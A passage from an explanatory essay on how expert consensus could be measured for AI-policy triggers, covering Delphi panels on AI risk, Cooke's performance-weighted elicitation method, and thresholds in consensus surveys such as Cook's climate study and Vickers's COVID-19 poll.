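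Some researchers grade consensus instead of setting a single threshold. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of European AI governance with 29 experts, classes agreement above 80 per cent as high consensus, above 70 as medium and above 60 as low. Agreement of 65 per cent would be low consensus in that study but no consensus in the stroke study.

A more important ambiguity for a trigger is what the experts' agreement refers to. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* distinguishes agreement with a statement from agreement among the experts. If all 50 members of a panel rate a danger as negligible, they agree with each other perfectly but reject the claim that the danger is serious. A trigger for tightening policy that measured only how close the answers were would then impose restrictions that the whole panel thought unnecessary.

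### The 272-expert study of AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI on a much larger scale. Their panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts (79 per cent) completed them all.

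The team recruited experts in four ways and could track the response for two of them, direct invitations and nominations by colleagues. Of the 826 people it invited in those two ways, 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The team accepts that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to AI that pursues its own goals. They answered the detailed questions only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic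 harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts used separate five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI developers and AI users, were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They also rated the vulnerability of 14 industries.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, each other's anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. In at least one published example, an AI system wrote the summaries. The questionnaire came with each expert's earlier answers filled in. This saved time, but it makes unchanged answers harder to interpret, because an expert who clicked through without thinking looks the same as one who reconsidered all their answers and kept them.

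Under the first assumption, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With precautions, that figure fell to 12 per cent, and four other risks also stayed above 10 per cent: weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The experts generally saw AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible for acting.

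The team counted ratings of vulnerability and responsibility as showing consensus if at least 90 per cent were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. With 50 ratings, that means at least 45 within a point and at least 31 on the median. The table applies this rule to two invented sets of 50 ratings.

| Rating | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all vulnerable) | 1 | 1 |
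| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (the median in both sets) | 33 | 28 |
| 5 (extremely vulnerable) | 8 | 11 |
| Within one point of the median | 47 (94%) | 47 (94%) |
| Exactly on the median | 33 (66%) | 28 (56%) |
| Result | Consensus | No consensus |

The sets differ because five people each moved one point. The first condition can also fail by itself. If 44 members chose 4 and the other six chose 1, only 88 per cent would be within a point of the median, so those six would block consensus.

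The paper gives three versions of its rule. The methods section requires more than 60 per cent on the median, a supplementary file requires more than 50, and the notes to the charts include only the 90 per cent condition. The second set in the table fails the first version and passes the other two. This is a small slip in a research paper, but the same inconsistency in a statute would give both sides a good case in court.

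Experts agreed most at the top of the scale. Among pairings of a group with a risk, 81 per cent reached consensus where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is in most danger and differ about the middle cases. Some of this contrast results from how medians work on a five-point scale. The median can only be 5, the highest rating, if about half the panel chose 5. A median of 3 can come from a panel that mostly chose 3 or from one that split between 1 and 5, so some of the "moderate" medians may reflect disagreement.

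The team also separates factual disagreement from disagreement about values. Better evidence might settle who is exposed to a risk, since that is largely a factual question. But experts' views on who is responsible for the risk depend heavily on their values, for example when they judge how much blame belongs to a company that only supplies the computing power. More Delphi rounds might clarify the dispute over responsibility, but there is no reason to expect them to end it.

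### Why the probabilities had no threshold

Saeri and colleagues published averages and the combined spread of answers for the severity estimates, instead of applying a consensus rule. Each expert had given a spread of probabilities across severity levels, and reducing it to one rating would have hidden how uncertain the expert was. Two people might both consider "severe" harm the most likely outcome, while one gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent. Under a rule based only on the most likely level, they would count as agreeing, although they differ thirtyfold on the outcome that probably matters most to a government. The panel did differ in this way, and disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

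The finding about 18 of the 24 risks is therefore about averages. If nine experts put a risk at 5 per cent and one puts it at 60, the average is 10.5 per cent, about twice what nine of the ten think. Someone drafting a trigger could instead count the experts who put the risk above a fixed probability, as the water law does, and anyone could try this because the team has made its data public. The count would lose the detail that the team wanted to keep, but that may be acceptable for a rule that officials can apply.

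MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web summary of the study, states in a heading that 18 of the 24 risks "have more than a 10% chance" of causing catastrophic outcomes. The paper more carefully describes the figures as a summary of what experts believe, and warns that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10 per cent line. It also notes that the panel are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, at 800 million deaths in one case. This gap means the tournaments offer little support for the panel's numbers, though it doesn't show that the panel is wrong.

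Repeated rounds also cannot fix a question that doesn't fit its rating scale. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale described only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, and experts told the organisers that they struggled to answer. The team left the results out of its main charts and asked readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

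### Two smaller panels on what to do

Stahl and colleagues hoped that a Delphi study would identify the most pressing ethical and human rights problems of AI and the best responses to them. They approached 231 experts and ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020. In the first, experts named problems and possible responses. In the second, they rated 52 responses for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, they chose up to three of the 15 highest-scoring responses.

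No clear consensus emerged. The most popular choice, better methods for testing AI systems, received 16 votes from 43 respondents. The top 15 were mostly broad measures, such as education campaigns and sharing good practice, and included no proposals for legislation. Stahl and colleagues suggest that "AI" covers too many technologies for experts to agree on remedies, and that the problems are too closely connected to solve one at a time.

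The study's design may have contributed. The three rounds produced 41, 26 and 43 usable responses, so at least 17 people in the last round had given no usable answer in the one before. The ethics approval required the team to collect data anonymously, so it couldn't track individuals between rounds. When the answers changed, the team couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had replied. A policy trigger would need answers to be anonymous to other panel members but not to the organisers.

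The last round, like the UCL survey's question about people's main worry, measured priorities, so a low share for one remedy doesn't mean that few experts supported it. One question in the 272-expert study, which asked for the three risks that worried the panel most, had the same limitation. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. A drafter who wants to know whether experts accept a claim should ask about that claim alone.

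*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on the other small panel, which questioned 24 US experts over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts judged 11 categories of measures and were not very hopeful about any. The two most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

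This is compatible with the view of the 272 experts, who gave governments much of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks. Someone can believe that governments ought to act and also that they won't, or that they would do it badly. An official who wanted expert backing for mandatory audits could cite the larger study, and an opponent could cite the smaller one, but neither panel answered whether requiring audits would prevent a catastrophe.

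By the last round, the 24 experts had become more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible. They may have persuaded each other with good arguments, or simply conformed to the group's view. They may also have been responding to the news, since a new US president took office that January. To separate these causes, organisers could give a second group the same questionnaires without feedback and see whether its answers also changed. Political feasibility is a poor subject for a trigger, because a published finding that a law cannot pass may discourage legislators who would have voted for it.

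## Cooke's method of weighting experts by tested accuracy

Cooke's method gives more weight to the answers of experts who do well on a test, whereas Delphi panels usually weight every member's answer equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, introduced the method in the late 1980s. It is also called the classical model because its scoring borrows from classical statistical tests.

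The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, and the experts do not. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many contained Salmonella? Nobody expects an expert to know the figure. Instead, each expert gives three numbers:

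- a 5% quantile, which the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below
- a median, which the true answer is equally likely to be above or below
- a 95% quantile, which the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding

Someone who answered 100, 250 and 800 would be 90 per cent sure that the number lay between 100 and 800. The true figure was 200.

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a typical study. The organisers try out the questions on one expert, then bring the panel together to discuss the subject, explain the scoring and practise on about five seeds. Each expert then answers alone with an interviewer, for half a day at most, because people tire after about two hours. The experts give the same three numbers for the seeds and for the questions the organisers need answered.

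### Scoring calibration

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count where the true answers to the N seed questions fell, which gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). They then calculate how far s diverges from p:

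I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match p exactly, so the organisers need to know how much divergence luck could produce. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of each other, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score C is the chance that a variable with this distribution, written χ²₃, is at least as large as the expert's result:

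C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s,p))

A score of 0.6 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse 60 per cent of the time. The table shows some possible results with 20 seeds.

| True answers in each interval, lowest to highest | What went wrong | 2N·I(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Ranges slightly too narrow | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | Ranges too narrow | 6.1 | 0.10 |
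| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Ranges far too narrow | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges too wide | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | Medians mostly too low | 8.7 | 0.03 |

In the fourth row every observed share is 0.25, so I(s,p) = 0.25 × (ln 5 + ln 0.556 + ln 0.556 + ln 5), or about 0.511. Multiplying by 2N, which is 40, gives 20.4. This expert's ranges should have contained about 18 of the 20 true answers but contained only ten. The expert in the last row had 18 true answers inside the ranges but still scored badly because most of them were above the median.

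### From scores to a combined answer

An expert can avoid a terrible calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which are of little use to anyone. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. It is the average, over the seed questions, of

I(f,g) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ)

In this formula, f is the expert's distribution for one question, and g is a background distribution that spreads probability evenly over the question's full range. That range covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, plus a small margin at each end. The sum runs over the four intervals, where pⱼ is the probability the expert gives to interval j and rⱼ is the fraction of the full range that the interval covers. For questions whose possible answers differ by factors of thousands, the organisers measure the range on a logarithmic scale.

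If the full range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 on a question has an information score of 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, K:

w = C × K if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

Here α is a cut-off for poor calibration. Suppose the cautious expert had the perfect result in the table, the confident one had the 5, 5, 5, 5 result, and their information scores were typical of all their answers. Even without a cut-off, the cautious expert's weight would be 0.23 and the confident one's about 0.00016, or 0.07 per cent of the total. The confident expert would get so little weight, despite being five times as informative, because their calibration score would be about 7,000 times lower.

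The method uses a cut-off because, in theory, experts can then expect the most weight over a long series of questions only if they state what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cut-off, so the software chooses the value that gives the combined answer the best score on the seeds. This can leave a single expert with all the weight, as it did in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed.

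The organisers combine the answers to a question by taking the weighted average of the experts' distributions: Σ wₑfₑ / Σ wₑ, where wₑ is the weight of expert e and fₑ is that expert's distribution. Averaging the experts' three numbers instead would be simpler, but it can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions keeps about half the probability near each expert's range. In the Salmonella example, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true figure of 200, with or without performance weights.

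### How experts do on the test

Most experts do poorly when tested on questions about their own fields. Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of 530 experts, in 49 studies since 2006, had calibration scores so low that a statistician would reject their probabilities at the usual 5 per cent level. Only about one in twenty perfectly calibrated experts would score that low by chance.

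Calibration also varies greatly among experts on the same panel. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 of these studies, in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. This ratio exaggerates the difference in skill because the score falls steeply as calibration worsens, but counting every expert equally ignores the difference.

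Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out that age, experience and reputation among colleagues rarely predict which experts will perform best. Testing experts could therefore make arguments about who belongs on an AI panel less heated. Company researchers and academics could both join, and their answers to the seed questions would determine each person's influence.

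The simpler alternative is to give every expert's distribution equal weight. This often works well because experts' errors partly cancel out. In 25 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, the equal-weight combination was better calibrated than the expert with the highest combined score. Equal weighting also needs no seed questions, while a full study with them typically takes one to three months of staff time. Performance-based weights have to improve on equal weighting by enough to justify that work.

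### Do the weights help?

When researchers use the same seeds to set the weights and to judge the result, performance weights almost always win. Hemming and colleagues count 76 wins in 78 studies. This test is generous because the weights have already been fitted to the seeds used to judge them. A fairer test, called out-of-sample testing, uses some of the seeds to set the weights and others to judge the result.

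For each of the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 per cent of the seeds, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the weights made no difference. The combined score, calibration multiplied by information, was typically 1.44 times the equal-weight score, much less than the 3.36 times found when the same seeds were used to set and test the weights. In individual studies the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 7.5, so performance weighting sometimes made the score considerably worse.

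Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. The gain came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On seeds not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Narrower ranges would help an official who needs to know whether a quantity is above some limit, provided the ranges still contain the true value.

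The same paper also compares single best guesses. A simple average of the experts' medians typically missed the true answer by 1.65 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and by 1.46 times as much as the median of the equal-weight one. Asking for ranges and averaging the distributions equally therefore cut the typical error by about 32 per cent, and performance weighting cut the remaining error by about 12 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is probably too high, because the same seeds were used to set the weights and to test them. A government that could not find good seeds would still get most of the benefit by collecting ranges and averaging the distributions equally.

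### Clemen's objection

The dispute about out-of-sample accuracy goes back to Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

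Cooke argues that the test is biased because removing a question that one expert answered well lowers that expert's weight just before the combined forecast is tested on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two people who disagree about a coin. One gives heads an 80 per cent chance and the other 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails they get equal weight, and the combined chance of tails is 50 per cent. If a researcher removes one tail, leaving five heads and four tails, the first person gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of the missing tail falls to 32 per cent. Removing a head instead lowers the combined chance of heads to 32 per cent. Over all ten tosses, the combined forecast looks about a hundred times less accurate than it is.

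The bias is real, although the example doesn't show how much of Clemen's result it explains. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke offered a different test, using 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each. Half the seeds set the weights and the other half tested them, then the halves swapped roles. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the odds of this happening by luck at about one in 800, but that is the figure for 21 or more wins. For 20 or more, it is about one in 200. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because each study supplied two of the comparisons.

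Other researchers had mixed results with Clemen's test. Colson and Cooke describe two analyses by Lin and Cheng. One covered 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, while the other covered 40 and found none. Colson and Cooke distrust both because some of the scores don't match the published ones. Colson and Cooke's own larger tests are the best evidence available, but Cooke helped to write them, so it matters that the data are public and sceptics can repeat the work.

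Clemen also asked whether experts have a reason to be honest about each question, since Cooke's method scores their answers as a set. Cooke replied that scoring answers one by one can reward the wrong person. In his example, two forecasters give a chance of rain for each of 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 per cent of the days given a 5 per cent chance, on 15 per cent of those given 15 per cent, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50 per cent and always rains when it is above. A standard rule that scores each day separately gives the second forecaster the higher mark, 0.835 against 0.665.

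Cooke considers this a fault in the rule, because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But that forecaster separated the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, and most people deciding whether to take an umbrella would prefer those forecasts. A trigger also has to give a yes-or-no answer, so its designers might reasonably care more than Cooke does about whether an expert can tell true claims from false ones.

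### Can anyone measure expertise?

Gene Rowe, who co-wrote the 1999 review of Delphi experiments, and Fergus Bolger doubt that unequal weights of any kind help much. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues summarise the critics' argument that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure. If high scores are mostly luck, weighting by them replaces a broad average with the opinions of a few experts who happened to score well.

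Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe argued in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle the matter. They have a point, because the existing data come mainly from seed questions, and organisers seldom learn the true answers to the questions of interest.

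Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences could be luck. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real people's answers. If the differences were luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled versions, whereas luck would produce only two or three such studies.

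This is strong evidence that some people are consistently better than others across a set of seed questions, but it doesn't show that the same people are better on the question of interest, which may be harder or depend on different knowledge. The researchers also estimate that in about a fifth of the panels, luck could explain the differences.

Hemming and colleagues tested the method on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and found that performance weights can improve a panel's answer, but that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance. Colson and Cooke found that the weights helped most when a panel included at least one very well calibrated expert, and that the numbers of experts and seed questions made little difference. This would be a problem for drafters, who cannot write a law that requires a panel to include such an expert.

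### A volcano and the ice sheets

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in July 1995. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that the eruption killed 21 people, forced the evacuation of about 60 per cent of the island, and reduced the population from 11,000 to about 4,000. The scientists monitoring the volcano disagreed widely about what it would do next, so they adopted a formal procedure for collecting their judgements. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes more than 17 years of regular risk assessments, from 1997 to 2014.

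A typical question asked for the probability of some event within the next year, given current conditions. According to *Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (Aspinall, 2013), the team fed the experts' distributions into a computer simulation of casualties to estimate how likely different death tolls were under different evacuation strategies.

Cooke and colleagues call the method a key procedure for supporting decisions during the eruption on Montserrat. The scientists there estimated the danger, but somebody else still had to decide how much danger was acceptable. A consensus trigger would give experts more power, because legislators would make that decision in advance when they chose the threshold.

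In two studies on Montserrat, performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions. In one, with 11 experts and eight seeds, the performance-weighted answer had a calibration score of 0.66, compared with 0.53 for equal weights, and was more than twice as informative. In a later study with 77 experts, performance weights scored 0.61 and equal weights 0.39, but the study used only five seeds, which are too few to distinguish skill from luck with much confidence.

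In Cooke and Goossens's published results, a single expert had all the weight in both studies. But Cooke explains that Aspinall prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some influence, and that the published figures apply the optimised cut-off to Aspinall's data so that readers can compare them with other studies. The cut-off therefore determined whether the answer came from 77 people or one. A law would have to fix the cut-off in advance, like the stopping rule in a Delphi study.

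In another prominent application, published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, used the method to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to future sea levels. Cooke and colleagues report that the study used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and that agreeing on the best questions took longer than producing them.

They also used the study to show how unstable the weights can be. They calculated the weights for each of the 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one version. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, so leaving out a different three questions could give all the weight to a different expert. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. This instability may be acceptable in a forecast that officials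 read alongside other evidence, but it is a serious weakness in a legal trigger, because anyone who disliked the result could claim that three of the questions were unfair.

### Why a combined answer is not agreement

Cooke's method combines experts' uncertainty without measuring how much they agree. Cooke and Goossens state that structured expert judgement "cannot have expert agreement as its goal", because science is the process by which experts come to agree. *The Cooke Method* (Resources, 2010) reports a similar warning from Aspinall that forcing a consensus in a complex situation can be counterproductive.

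Cooke and Goossens instead want "rational consensus", in which everyone involved accepts a method for combining the answers before they know the result. They don't have to believe the result, but anyone who later rejects it has to show that the method broke some scientific principle. Politicians who adopt a consensus trigger make a similar commitment, but agreeing to a procedure doesn't show how many experts accept the claim.

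The difference could decide whether a trigger fires. Suppose the organisers of the water law replace their yes-or-no claim with an estimate of how many of 100 typical utilities the best AI system on public sale could break into. The law would restrict developers if the combined distribution gave at least an 80 per cent chance that the number was above 50. A member who did far better than the rest on the seeds might receive all the weight. If that member were 95 per cent sure that the number was above 50, the restrictions would apply even if the other 29 members were sure that it was below 10. Under a headcount, only one member in 30 would count as agreeing.

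The single expert might well be right, and a government that trusted the test would have good reason to act, but it couldn't honestly call the result a consensus. A law could require both a high combined probability and a minimum level of agreement, which would guard against one person's mistake but would also miss more real dangers. At the least, the organisers should publish the equal-weight result and each expert's answers alongside the weighted result.

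### What makes a good seed question

The method depends on the quality of its seed questions. Hemming and colleagues say that these questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real questions, use the same format, and make experts express their uncertainty. They should not be easy to guess, or so hard that an expert could not form a reasonable judgement. Where possible, predictions are better than questions about the past, and at least two people who know the field should check that the questions are fair.

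Some of the studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed came close to this ideal. For a property investment firm, the organisers tested experts on office rents in large Dutch cities before asking about rents in the firm's own buildings. In a study of Dutch flood defences, the seeds were comparisons of predicted and measured water levels about two metres above a baseline, and the real questions were about the same comparison above 3.5 metres. The subject and format matched, but the experts had to extrapolate from ordinary high water to extreme floods. MIRI's treaty drafters worry about a similar extrapolation, from the AI systems researchers can test safely to superintelligence.

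The test questions in a study of space debris were poorly chosen. The organisers asked how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Although the questions were on the right subject, the experts had no relevant knowledge to draw on. General-knowledge questions are no substitute, because performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field, according to Cooke and Goossens.

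Even good seed questions leave some doubt about whether experts who do well on them will also do well on the real questions. Cooke and Goossens expect that doubt to last, since nobody can observe the answers to most of the real questions. They advise giving up on rational consensus if organisers can't find any suitable seeds. The alternatives are to survey the range of expert opinion or to give each interest group equal weight. Seeds are much easier to write for an AI system's hacking ability than for its moral status.

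## Setting the threshold that counts as consensus

Cooke's method produces a combined probability. A law that depends on expert agreement also needs a measure of how much the experts agree and a threshold for that measure. Legislators tend to argue about the threshold, but the choice of measure can matter just as much.

### One panel, six rules

Suppose all 30 members of the water law's panel reply. Six put the probability of the claim at 5 per cent, nine at 65, nine at 75 and six at 95. The table applies six plausible rules to these answers. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers.

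| Statistic | Result | Rule | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who think the claim more likely than not | 80% | At least 75% | Yes |
| Share who put the probability at 80% or more | 20% | At least two thirds | No |
| Interquartile range | 10 points | At most 20 points | Yes |
| Share within 10 points of the median | 60% | At least 75% | No |
| Median probability | 70% | At least two thirds | Yes |
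| Mean probability | 62% | At least two thirds | No |

The six sceptics are nearly sure that the claim is false, but if they had each answered 60 per cent, the median and interquartile range would be the same, while the mean would rise from 62 to 73 per cent. The median can therefore hide strong disagreement from a minority. The mean is easier to manipulate because a few extreme answers can change it.

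The interquartile range and the share near the median measure only how close the answers are, so a law that used either would need a second condition about which way the panel leans, as some Delphi consensus rules do. Counting the members above a stated probability avoids that problem, and anyone can check the count. Its weakness is that small changes in answers near the threshold can change the count a lot. If the nine members at 75 per cent moved up to 80, the share in the table's second row would jump from 20 to 50 per cent.

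Such conflicts also occur on real panels. For *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a review of ways to consult experts, 11 specialists ranked six methods by rigour. For five of the six, the most common rank matched the review team's proposed rank, which looks like agreement. But Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.04. The team sensibly did not treat the result as an endorsement of its ranking.

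### People who take no position

A percentage also depends on whom or what the organisers leave out. The best-known example is the finding of 97 per cent agreement in climate research that humans are causing global warming. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) reports volunteers' ratings of the abstracts of 11,944 papers. Of these, 32.6 per cent endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7 per cent rejected it, 0.3 per cent expressed uncertainty and 66.4 per cent took no position. The 97 per cent figure excludes the abstracts that took no position.

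The 97 per cent figure is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 abstracts that took a position or expressed uncertainty. Endorsements make up 33 per cent of all the abstracts. Someone who counted only rejections could report that 99.3 per cent of all the abstracts did not dispute human-caused warming. All three figures are correct, but only two would meet a 90 per cent threshold.

The case for leaving out abstracts that take no position is that scientists rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?*, published by Skeptical Science, the website whose volunteers did the rating, describes a test of this idea on 331 geology papers. Only 29 per cent of the abstracts endorsed plate tectonics, even implicitly, and none rejected it. Counting abstracts that take no position as doubtful would therefore show less agreement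 about plate tectonics than about climate change.

Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers based on the full text. The share with no position fell to 35.5 per cent, and 97.2 per cent of the rest endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. Only 14 per cent of the authors replied, but their ratings suggest that many abstracts that stated no position belonged to papers that endorsed this view.

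Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, argued that the 97 per cent claim "does not stand" because the sample was unrepresentative and full of irrelevant papers, the ratings were poor, and Cook's team had not released enough data for others to check the key results. The team's *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2014) traces Tol's slightly lower estimate to a calculation error that added about 300 nonexistent rejections, and notes that Tol agrees the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human-caused warming.

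The dispute over Cook's count hardly affects the conclusion about the climate, but it could decide a legal case. Adding 300 rejections would lower the consensus from 97 per cent to about 90, so whether a law with a 95 per cent threshold was triggered would depend on which count was correct.

Leaving out papers that take no position is also harder to defend when a claim is new, because their silence may mean that nobody has looked into it. If only four members of a panel of 30 take a position and all four agree, agreement among those with a position is 100 per cent. A trigger that ignores abstentions should therefore require a minimum number of members to take a position.

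### Vickers's 95 per cent

Asking scientists directly avoids having to interpret what their papers leave out. In the 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher of science Peter Vickers proposed that a claim is settled when at least 95 per cent of a large and diverse scientific community agrees with it. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) then tested a fast way to measure such agreement.

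In June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists, nearly all at the coordinators' own institutions. Each email contained a personal link that let the recipient vote once on whether science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team kept the request short because scientists delete long ones. It received 6,807 replies within four weeks, a response rate of 33.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a leading survey on climate change.

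Agreement was 93.2 per cent, so a claim that hardly any scientist would dispute fell short of Vickers's threshold. Halfway through, after 4,505 replies, agreement had been 95.2 per cent, which was above the threshold. Only about 89 per cent of the people who replied later agreed, so those who never replied might have agreed even less often. Because the result depended on when the survey closed, a law would need to fix the closing date in advance.

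Whether a vote reaches the threshold also depends on how it is scored. Organisers can count neutral votes or drop them, and can weight "strongly agree" the same as "agree" or twice as much, so one set of votes has four possible scores. Vickers and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct answer to whether the health scientists in their sample reached 95 per cent.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. At Argentina's national research council, agreement was only 78 per cent. The team suspected that "beyond reasonable doubt" is awkward in Spanish, and that scientists who received the question from a philosopher took it as a test of philosophical subtlety. Six months later the team asked again, this time whether scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, and over 99 per cent of 143 respondents agreed. Coda Story reports that in an earlier trial with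 an even simpler question, Vickers asked colleagues about the colour of grass, expecting a consensus, but they argued about whether colour is a property of objects at all.

Vickers and colleagues now recommend comparing each result with a baseline instead of using an absolute score. If the same method gives about 93 per cent for a claim as secure as the cause of COVID-19, another claim should not need more than that to count as a solid consensus. This is good advice for researchers, but if a law used a baseline, people would argue about which claim should set it. The 93 per cent result does at least show that a threshold of 95 per cent is nearly unreachable in a broad poll, however strong the evidence.

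John Cook, who led the climate study, thinks such polls can be too broad. He points out in *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026), a Science news story, that agreement about climate change is higher among climate scientists than among earth scientists generally. Vickers replies that a narrow sample is easier to bias and may miss minority opinions that later prevail. The pilot doesn't settle the matter, because its claim was too well known for specialist knowledge to make much difference, and 93.5 per cent of physicists agreed with it. The team also invited only academics, which would matter more for AI, because a similar poll would leave out everyone who works at an AI company.

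### Later polls

The team has since used the method on a question with much weaker evidence. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues polled 521 astrobiologists in 2024. They found that 86.6 per cent agreed that life of at least a basic kind probably exists elsewhere, 11.5 per cent were neutral and fewer than 2 per cent disagreed. Without the neutral votes, agreement would be about 98 per cent. The team still thinks the result justifies only moderate confidence, because the experts had little direct evidence. A trigger based on agreement alone would treat this result the same as one supported by decades of experiments.

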